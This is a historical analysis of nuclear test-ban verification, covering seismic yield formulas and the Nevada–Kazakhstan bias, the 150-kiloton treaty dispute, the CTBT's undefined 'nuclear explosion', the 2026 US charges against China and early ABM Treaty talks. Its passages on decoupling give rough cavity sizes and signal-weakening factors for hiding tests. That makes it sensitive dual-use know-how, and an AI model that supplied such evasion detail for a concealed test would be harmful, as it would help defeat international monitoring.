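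m = log(*a*/*T*) + a correction for distance

Stations record different readings for the same test because local rock focuses or amplifies seismic waves, so analysts correct for each station's usual deviation and average the readings from many stations.

The next step converts the magnitude, M, into a yield, Y, in kilotons:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

Seismologists find the constants A and B by fitting a line to explosions of known yield. The official American values were secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gave a formula for large explosions in hard rock at the Nevada test site that amounts to A = 3.96 and B = 0.8. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, overestimating the magnitude by just 0.1 raises the yield estimate by a third.

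The constants came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviet Union's main test site was in Kazakhstan, where the geology differs from Nevada's. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep below it is unusually hot, may be partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old and cold, and transmits the wave strongly. An explosion there therefore looks larger from a distance than an identical one in Nevada, and an analyst who leaves out the bias correction will overestimate its yield.

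The United States had seen this effect on its own territory. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island with rock unlike Nevada's. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With Evernden and Marsh's constants, that error corresponds to a bias of 0.46 magnitude units.

How much to subtract for Kazakhstan became the main technical dispute. The largest Soviet tests of the late 1970s and early 1980s had magnitudes of about 6.2. Evernden and Marsh's formula gives these yields for such a reading:

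| Bias correction (magnitude units) | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 631 |
| 0.20 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 173 |

By the same arithmetic, a treaty limit expressed in magnitude would probably have allowed the United States larger tests than the Soviet Union. One option Lodal and Sonnenfeldt considered was a ceiling of magnitude 5.75, which they estimated would allow Soviet tests of about 140 kilotons. With a bias of 0.35, that ceiling would have allowed about 170 kilotons in Nevada's hard rock but only around 60 in Kazakhstan.

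Seismologists could estimate the bias without visiting the Soviet site. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, and Lg waves, which the crust traps, largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. When researchers compared explosions that produced equal surface waves, the Nevada tests had P-wave magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 units lower than the Soviet tests. P waves also travel more slowly through hot rock, and Evernden and Marsh used P-wave arrival times to derive a bias of 0.45 for the Kazakhstan site.

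### Random error, systematic error and the chance of cheating

Random error varies unpredictably between measurements, like the small differences between thermometers around a city. Systematic error is the same every time, as if every thermometer had its zero in the wrong place. Taking more readings reduces random error but not systematic error. A mistaken bias correction causes systematic error because it shifts the estimated yield of every explosion at the site by the same proportion.

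An uncertainty factor of 2 means that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 of 100 cases. (In 1974 officials had used a 90 per cent range. The Office of Technology Assessment equates their factor of 2 with about 2.5 on the later convention, though a log-normal calculation gives 2.3.) Analysts can reduce the random part by combining independent methods. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor F is

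F = e^(ln K / √Z)

For K = 2, combining two methods gives a factor of 2^0.71, or 1.6, and combining three gives 2^0.58, or 1.5. In practice some methods deserve more weight than others. At the Nevada site, the factor was 1.45 for P waves alone, 1.74 for Lg waves and 2.13 for a third measure based on surface waves. A weighted average of all three reduced it to 1.33. Many seismologists thought the same approach would give 1.5 or 1.6 in Kazakhstan, with the unresolved bias accounting for the difference from Nevada.

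Officials often described the factor-of-2 uncertainty in yield estimates as room to cheat. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The 95 percent refers to the whole range from 75 to 300 kilotons, and a 300-kiloton test has about a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less.

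A smaller violation is the more realistic worry. Suppose that a government tests at 200 kilotons and its rival's yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, all of it from random error. The errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, so ln 2 (0.693) corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 0.354. An estimate of 150 kilotons or less would be too low by at least ln(200/150), which is 0.288, or 0.81 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 21 per cent. If the errors in different tests are independent, the chance that the estimates for five such tests are all 150 kilotons or less is 0.208⁵, or roughly 1 in 2,600.

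This multiplication assumes that the errors are independent. If the whole factor of 2 came from one unknown bias shared by every explosion at the site, the five readings would all be too low together, and the chance would still be 21 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment used a similar method to calculate that two tests at 300 kilotons would both read 150 or less about once in 1,600 times. But the same study states that most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests near the limit was systematic, because nobody had calibrated the site. Its odds are therefore too reassuring. The study's better argument is that a shared error helps a cheat only if it makes tests look small and the cheat can count on that, whereas the American error made Soviet tests look large.

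A cheat's tests also don't need to read below 150 kilotons, since nobody would bring a serious charge over a reading of 160. The study compares this to police ignoring drivers recorded slightly over the speed limit, and suggests that it would take a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. With a random error of a factor of 2, a single 200-kiloton test has a 44 per cent chance of reading 190 or less, and the chance that five in a row all do so is about 1 in 60. But a quarter of permitted tests at 150 kilotons would read above 190. No cut-off for single tests works well with errors this large, so a government has to estimate the bias correctly and then judge the whole series of tests.

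### The charge of "likely violation"

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that a bias correction was needed. It recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh are more critical, saying that the government set the correction at 0.2 "by bureaucratic fiat" when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40.

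The panel's caution predictably led to overestimates of Soviet yields. With the Nevada formula, using a bias of 0.2 when the true value is 0.35 to 0.40 multiplies every yield estimate by 1.5 to 1.8. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would then appear to be between about 230 and 270 kilotons.

Critics of the treaty saw the correction as the political step. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Carter administration of adjusting the figures to avoid a confrontation. Its best argument relied on comparing explosions at the same site, which analysts can do quite accurately whatever the bias, because the explosions all share it. The largest tests in Kazakhstan after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones were at about 300 kilotons. The later ones could have complied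 only if the Soviets had spent more than two years testing at about half the limit or less, which the foundation found incredible.

The comparison was sound, but it could not show which group of tests was at 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment gave reasons to think it was the later group. Tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets may have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic. The Soviets had also offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakhstan site, which would have exposed past violations along with future ones. These reasons are not conclusive, but they make the foundation's inference much weaker.

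The Reagan administration sided with the critics. It reported to Congress in 1985 and 1987 that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation" of the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine blame the undersized correction for the charge. But that doesn't explain why the charge lasted, since the government raised the correction several times over the decade and the head of the arms control agency was still repeating the charge in June 1988. By then he was partly treating doubt as evidence, telling a House committee that the United States called violation likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

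The Office of Technology Assessment had published its study the month before. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. All the Soviet estimates fell within the scatter expected from a country that tested up to but not above 150 kilotons. Using a bias of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated an average yield of about 150 kilotons for the six largest Kazakhstan tests between 1976 and 1986.

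Specialists who saw no proof of cheating still disagreed about how large the tests were. Evernden and Marsh estimated that five of the largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, even assuming a bias of 0.45. They thought a larger bias, an unusual rock type or small errors in the formula might explain the excess, but acknowledged that the tests might have been slightly over the limit.

The study also criticised how officials had decided how much accuracy was enough. In 1974 they had accepted a factor of 2. By the late 1980s the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy it claimed for a new measuring method it favoured. The study concluded that seismology could match that if the two countries calibrated their test sites.

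Administration witnesses told a House hearing on 28 June 1988 that the study was "flawed" and that nobody should use it to challenge the government's approach to the negotiations. The committee asked for technical evidence and received none. In a foreword to the printed transcript, its chairman rebuked the witnesses for "unsupportable and unsubstantiated charges". This account comes from van der Vink and Paine, who were not neutral. Van der Vink had directed the study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But the foreword is a published congressional document, and the administration had good reason to produce evidence if it had any.

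### Measuring at the test site

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes and short-circuits the cable, starting at the point nearest the bomb and moving upwards. Equipment at the surface records how quickly the unbroken length shrinks. Analysts use this rate to work out how fast the shock wave expanded, then estimate the yield using a model of the surrounding rock.

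This method also infers the yield from the movement of rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. When the yield is near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre changes the result by about 50 kilotons. The result also depends on which readings are used. For Piledriver, an American test in granite with a known yield of 62 kilotons, readings from a 4.5-millisecond window gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a 3.7-millisecond window gave 60. An analyst would need experience of similar tests in similar rock to know that the shorter window was the right one.

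A more basic limitation of CORRTEX is that it needs advance notice, a hole and the host's cooperation, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for monitoring a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed further test limits saw these limitations as virtues, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed talks on a ban. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that the Soviet weapons laboratories welcomed CORRTEX for the same reason.

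The two countries tried the method together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test called Kearsarge on 17 August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. According to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons with the distant instruments that the Americans had dismissed as unreliable.

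The reading of 163 kilotons did not mean that CORRTEX had failed. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, it is compatible with any yield from about 125 to 212 kilotons. American officials could reasonably conclude that it did not show a violation, but they had interpreted Soviet results less generously.

The experiment helped to settle the argument about bias. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter in a NATO-sponsored volume on monitoring test bans, reports that the results agreed with the earlier estimates of about 0.35. This conclusion assumes that both yields, which the governments had not published, were between 100 and 150 kilotons, as the rules of the experiment required. Further support came in 1989, when Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of these with estimates from Lg readings in Norway, and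 every estimate was within a factor of 1.3. The sample is small, but the estimates were this close even though the signals were weak and recorded far from the tests. In its February 1990 report, the Bush administration dropped the finding of "likely violation" and stated only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

New protocols replaced the original verification terms and allowed the parties to ratify both treaties in 1990. For any weapons test of 50 kilotons or more, the other side could measure the yield on site with a CORRTEX-type method and record the explosion at three named seismic stations inside the testing country. The Soviet stations were at Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk. Analysts could use a few on-site measurements to calibrate the seismic formula and rely on it from then on. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according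 to the Arms Control Association. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

### A threshold that falls as measurement improves

The parties had fixed the limit of 150 kilotons at a summit and kept it for sixteen years while seismology advanced. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed tying the limit to what instruments could monitor. A new treaty would start at 10 kilotons, a limit that nearly all experts thought could be monitored even if a party was determined to cheat. But the parties would build the monitoring network for a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons, with stations across the Soviet Union, calibrated test sites and special rules for large chemical explosions, which could mask a small nuclear one. After some years, they would know how well the network performed and could lower the limit to match, then repeat the process at periodic reviews.

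Such a treaty would have replaced disputed predictions with recorded results. In 1988 experts' estimates of the lowest limit that could be verified with a good internal network ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons, largely because the stations did not yet exist. The study warned that its scheme considered only verification. Governments might prefer a different limit, for instance one away from yields at which a small violation would be especially useful to weapon designers.

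The proposal also had a political weakness. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing, and van der Vink and Paine describe opponents of such limits as wary of ratifying even the 150-kiloton treaty because it might lead to a complete ban. A treaty with a falling threshold would have made that progression explicit, giving them a reason to reject even its initial limit.

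## Nuclear test bans without a yield limit

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958, and the later 150-kiloton treaty was a substitute for it. Under a complete ban, the parties don't have to argue over whether a test was 140 kilotons or 160. But they must be able to tell a small explosion from an earthquake and agree on what counts as a nuclear explosion.

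### What the experts agreed in 1958

After fallout from atmospheric tests alarmed the public, President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study how to monitor a test ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe a misunderstanding about its purpose. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow, and sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The US government thought the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

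The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. Both kinds produce sound waves, and tests in the air also produce radio waves and drifting debris. For underground tests, they had data from only one contained nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. The Soviet delegates believed that theory and records of TNT blasts could make up for the missing data, but the Americans found the Rainier readings too inconsistent to extrapolate from.

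Both sides accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first P wave lifts the ground at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake the rock slips and the ground drops first at some stations. With a small event, background noise hides this first movement at all but the nearest stations, so identifying smaller events requires a denser network. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviets offered 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events of 5 kilotons or more. The conference recommended a network based on this plan.

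Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent of events, and estimates of how many there would be ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The experts did not resolve whether every unidentified event should trigger an inspection, as the West wanted, or whether a commission should decide each case, with a veto for every member, as the Soviets wanted. They had also used a single explosion to estimate how well a network that did not yet exist would perform, and that explosion was a third the size of those the network was meant to detect.

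### Hardtack and the "big hole"

In October 1958 the United States held another test series, Hardtack II, which included eight underground explosions. Two of them, of 19 and 5 kilotons, gave useful seismic data. American seismologists decided that the stations nearest Rainier had given unusually large readings, and cut its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. This meant that an explosion of a given yield would resemble a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. In January 1959 the American delegate told Tsarapkin that the number of confusing earthquakes might be ten to fifteen times higher than the experts had thought, and that Penney's network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons.

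James Fisk, who had led the American experts, assured officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But the conclusions drawn from the new data were not more reliable. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists put the number at roughly zero. Romney had assumed far too many earthquakes and a network that was far too insensitive. The experts' 1958 estimate was therefore closer to the truth than the correction that discredited it, though this was partly luck, given so little data.

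Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a second objection, that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it, but in a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls stays low and the rock springs back. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviets "seemed stunned", as the physicist Hans Bethe later recalled, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

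A government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic, and experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed the effect but pointed to a factor below 300. Digging a large enough cavity would also be difficult. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a radius of about 20 metres for hiding one kiloton. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, 300 kilotons would need a radius of over 130 metres. The United States planned a cavity for a 100-ton shot in 1962, and by 1965 had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to excavate it. It was very doubtful that decoupling could hide a large test, but it could hide a small one, and opponents of a ban only needed to show that cheating was possible.

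### The magnitude limit of 1960

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the air and under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Joint research would allow the parties to lower the threshold later. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, provided all parties also refrained from smaller tests in the meantime.

Neither government yet knew about the bias between Nevada and Kazakhstan, so neither knew what it was agreeing to. The formulas that Richards and Zavales collect give these yields:

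| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American estimate, about 1960 | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada test site, published in 1981 | about 10 kilotons |
| Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, published in 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

The Soviet Union had accepted a limit that would have held its tests to about a quarter of the American yield. It could not have known this because it had never tested a nuclear weapon underground. There was a hint in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported that it shook the ground as much as 5 kilotons would in Nevada. Latter refused to believe the report because the Soviets had supplied no confirming details.

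The magnitude limit failed because the two countries disagreed about inspections, not because of geology. The United States wanted about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In August 1961 the United States offered to drop the limit in return for more inspections or monitoring posts, and three days later the Soviet Union resumed testing.

The 3-kiloton Gnome test in New Mexico that December exposed a serious flaw in the proposed inspection rules. The Soviets had suggested that inspectors could search only 200 square kilometres around an event's estimated location, and could never visit an event deeper than 60 kilometres. Gnome lay outside the area inspectors could have searched, and seismologists put its depth at 130 kilometres when it was about 350 metres. Either rule would have kept inspectors away from a real nuclear explosion, because both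 required more accuracy than seismology could provide.

### The treaty of 1963 and its debris clause

By 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev would allow two or three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August, avoided this dispute by banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Each side could detect tests in those three environments from outside the other's territory, so the treaty has no inspections and does not mention verification.

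The parties to the treaty moved their tests underground and complied with the bans on testing in other environments. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week, and conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development. The drafters had matched the ban to what instruments could detect, and so exempted underground tests, the kind that weapon designers could most easily accept being limited to.

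The drafters did have to define which underground tests were exempt. The treaty also bans an underground explosion if it causes radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the testing state. This was meant to stop a government from covering a surface bomb with a little earth and calling the test underground. But the clause sets no minimum quantity of debris, and filters on aircraft can pick up minute traces.

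In January 1965 a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan, designed to dig a reservoir, threw up debris that reached Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government replied that the leak was too small to matter, and the United States let the issue drop. The Russian text helped the Soviet case, since it refers to fallout where the English refers to debris. American tests leaked as well, and for two decades both governments mostly behaved as if the clause excused trivial amounts. That tolerance depended on neither side wanting to press a complaint, and it ended in 1985, when the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty through such leaks.

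### From five yield limits to zero

Talks on a complete ban resumed in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The five recognised nuclear powers bargained privately over very small tests that the treaty might still allow. Many of these were hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction starts but releases less energy than the chemical explosive that sets it off. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports what each government wanted:

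| Country | Yield it wanted to keep (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| United Kingdom | about 45 kilograms |
| Russia | up to 10 tonnes |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes |
| China | no declared figure, perhaps 500 tonnes if others insisted on a limit |

The American figure came from a safety standard. Designers call a warhead "one-point safe" if an accidental blow, such as a bullet strike, has less than one chance in a million of causing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. The United States therefore described 1.8 kilograms as zero with a margin for error. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, it wanted a side agreement among the five to permit tests up to that size.

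The proposed yield limits would have allowed tests of different military value. Modern warheads use a little deuterium and tritium gas to boost the first stage of the explosion. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) estimated that fission must release about 0.4 kilotons (400 tonnes) before boosting begins. A limit of 500 tonnes would have let designers test that step, and even 300 tonnes would have brought them close to it. A limit of a few kilograms would have let them study little beyond safety. China, which had conducted far fewer tests than the United States, suspected that the more advanced powers would learn more from tiny explosions than it could. It demanded "strict, precise and clear-cut texts" and a ban on any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". But it wanted to exempt nuclear explosions for engineering.

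France unintentionally broke the deadlock in 1995 when it announced a last series of tests in the Pacific. After fierce protests, it tried to make amends by supporting a ban on all tests. According to the Acronym Institute, the outrage and France's new position helped persuade President Clinton to choose a true zero-yield ban that August. On 16 August France confirmed that it also meant zero yield, and Britain followed on 14 September. In October, with Boris Yeltsin beside him, Clinton announced that they both supported zero yield, though Russia had not yet endorsed it itself.

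A zero-yield ban had an advantage over every limit in the table, because no government could complain that it favored a rival's laboratories. *The CTBT and Zero Yield* (Dorsey 2010), a presentation from one of the American weapons laboratories, adds that setting any threshold would have meant approving some level of testing.

### Why the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Its parties promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", a phrase taken from the 1963 treaty. Dorsey points out that the words "zero", "yield" and "threshold" do not appear in the 1996 treaty.

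According to UNIDIR, France, Russia, Britain and the United States had avoided a definition at the start of the talks so that they could continue low-yield tests. That motive should have disappeared once they accepted zero yield, but a definition based on literal zero would have been unworkable. By Dorsey's figures, eight kilograms of plutonium give off about 17 watts through radioactive decay alone, so in five minutes they release more energy than a gram of TNT. Laboratories also use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and these subcritical experiments release a little fission energy too. China's phrase, read strictly, could have banned them.

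The working rule depends on whether the material is supercritical, meaning that each fission causes more than one further fission on average, so the chain reaction grows. In subcritical material the average is less than one and the reaction dies out. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) reports that all the major negotiating parties understand the treaty to ban supercritical tests and allow subcritical ones. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) likewise counts hydronuclear tests as banned. Dorsey disagrees, at least in wording, and describes tiny "hydro-nuclear" yields as tacitly accepted. He seems to mean subcritical experiments, but even a specialist at a weapons laboratory could describe the rule this way fourteen years after the treaty was signed.

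The nuclear powers could have written the chain-reaction criterion into the treaty without naming a yield. But they would then have had to state openly that some weapons experiments remained lawful, while Indonesia was proposing to ban all weapons testing, explosive or not. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States lost some of the goodwill it had won by accepting a zero-yield ban when it announced a programme of subcritical tests in Nevada. Leaving the criterion out of the text let the nuclear powers avoid an argument over such experiments.

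### The accusations against Russia and China

The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Eight of them have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. All five recognised nuclear powers have declared voluntary halts to testing.

The United States has for several years accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear outside the White House what this meant, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested that it referred to "non-critical" tests. On 6 February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026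 from the United States Delegation*). He also said that China had prepared tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons, but gave no yield for the June 2020 test.

Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, soon gave some evidence. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, China's test site, and Yeaw said the signal looked like a single explosion, not mining or an earthquake. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that China denied the charge and called it "political manipulation". The Kremlin denied that either country had tested, according to torre.news' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*.

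The international monitoring network, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) initially reported that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged Chinese test. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited this statement in a rebuttal. But the network can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more, so the statement did not rule out a smaller one. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two events twelve seconds apart, both far below that level, and that the data alone were not enough to determine their cause.

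The formula for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan gives a rough yield of 5 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, assuming the bomb was packed tightly in rock. That yield is far below the range the formula was built for, and Lop Nor's geology may differ. Kitov cites chemical explosions showing that long, tunnel-like cavities weaken the signal by a factor of 5 to 10, which would raise the estimate to between 25 and 55 tonnes. A yield of 200 tonnes would require a cavity that weakened the signal about forty-fold. A well-shaped cavity could do that, but the magnitude alone gives no reason to assume it did.

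The two signals are also inconclusive. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes that closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. Floyd's published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a collapse in the same cavity, though location errors for such weak signals can be large. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for the surrounding region over three days and found 30 candidate events, most of them probably from mines and other industry, so one more small event is weak evidence of a bomb. A review of satellite images by the Center for Strategic and International Studies neither supported nor disproved the charge, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. The American government may have better secret evidence, but what it has published does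 not establish that a test took place.

Inspectors could have learned more if they had visited the site soon afterwards. The National Research Council judged that an unhindered inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tonnes, if seismologists could locate it precisely enough. The treaty allows such inspections only after it enters into force. A hydronuclear test with a yield of a few kilograms, the kind at issue between Washington and Moscow, would probably be too small for either seismometers or inspectors to detect.

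### Would a definition have prevented the disputes?

China warned in 1994 that loopholes and ambiguities would lead to "different interpretations, misunderstandings or disputes". The quarrels of 2025 and 2026 only partly bear this out, because the parties are arguing about facts that their instruments cannot establish. Defining "nuclear explosion" would not have made the instruments more sensitive. Beijing denies that there was a small explosion in 2020, and has not argued that one would have been lawful. Under the reading that the nuclear powers have publicly shared since the 1990s, a test of even a few tonnes breaks the rule. Moscow has accepted that reading. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, wrote in 2017 with the then head of the test-ban organisation that the treaty bans nuclear explosions "whatever the yield".

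A yield limit would probably have made things worse. To satisfy France or China, it would have had to be in the hundreds of tonnes, near the point where boosting becomes possible, and every party could have tested up to it. Monitors would have had to distinguish a lawful 300-tonne test from an unlawful 400-tonne one, with the same uncertainties that affected the 150-kiloton limit.

Leaving out the chain-reaction rule is harder to defend, because the rule has no number to dispute and the main powers say they accept it. Without it in the text, a government can carry out supercritical tests at very low yield and tell itself, or later its critics, that they were not explosions. A rival can also more easily cite vague "testing" as a reason to resume its own tests. In August 2026, Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing (Salem, 2026,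 *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explained that the blast, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Radiation detectors placed beside an experiment can in principle show whether a chain reaction sustained itself, which distant seismometers cannot do. If the visits are to cover small tests, the two governments will need to write down the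 rule that the treaty leaves out, perhaps as an agreed statement, so that the visitors know what to measure.

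## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and technologies not yet invented

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on defences against long-range nuclear missiles, they used an agreed statement to deal with weapons that did not exist yet. Missile defences then used radars to track an incoming warhead and a nuclear-armed rocket to destroy it, but physicists in both countries were already studying lasers for the same task. The negotiators had to decide whether the treaty should also cover whatever might replace rockets and radars.

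The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned missile defences covering a country's whole territory. Both governments expected that if one built a nationwide defence, the other would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty allowed each party two defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so each party relied on its own satellites and other monitoring equipment. It could raise questions in a new Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both governments met in private at least twice a year.

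A limit of 100 interceptors means little if the defender switches to a weapon that doesn't use them. In the late 1960s, a new type of carbon dioxide laser made weapon-level power seem possible. The United States had a secret programme on ground-based lasers against missiles, and the Soviet Union had begun a large effort on ground-based beam weapons. These lasers would have filled whole buildings, and one small enough to put in orbit seemed a long way off. This helps explain why the delegations settled the rule on space weapons within weeks but argued for months about lasers on the ground.

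### How the delegations arrived at Agreed Statement D

Historians know the talks mainly through American cables and memoranda and what American delegates later wrote and told Congress, a record the Soviet side never approved.

In August 1971 President Nixon instructed the American delegation to seek different rules for mobile and fixed defences. The parties would not develop, test or deploy any mobile defence, whatever its technology. They could develop and test new kinds of fixed, land-based defences, but not deploy them. The permission to develop and test protected the American laser programme. The delegates also had orders not to tell the Soviets which technologies the Americans had in mind.

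On 17 August the American delegates presented two draft paragraphs. One banned mobile launchers, interceptors and radars, along with "other devices to perform the functions of these components". The other banned the deployment of such devices even at fixed sites. The Soviet delegates asked how a treaty could limit something that nobody would specify. Some of their questions were attempts to learn about American research, but the delegates also worried that such a broad phrase might cover their large network of air defences.

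A working group under Sidney Graybeal and Viktor Karpov took up the paragraph on mobile systems. Karpov proposed replacing the list with the general phrase "ABM systems or components", and on 15 September told the Americans that this made the words about other devices unnecessary. Graybeal asked whether the new text meant "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed. In the resulting Article V, the parties promise not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

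The two sides took longer to agree on the definition of an ABM system. The Americans wanted to define it by its function, and the Soviets by its parts. On 20 December Raymond Garthoff offered a definition by function followed by the three known components. His Soviet counterpart, Oleg Grinevsky, suggested linking the two with a phrase such as "namely" or "consisting of". Garthoff reminded him that both sides recognised there could be future systems, and proposed "currently consisting of". Grinevsky returned the next day with his delegation's consent, and confided that some of its members had objected strongly. Article II therefore defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or their elements in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

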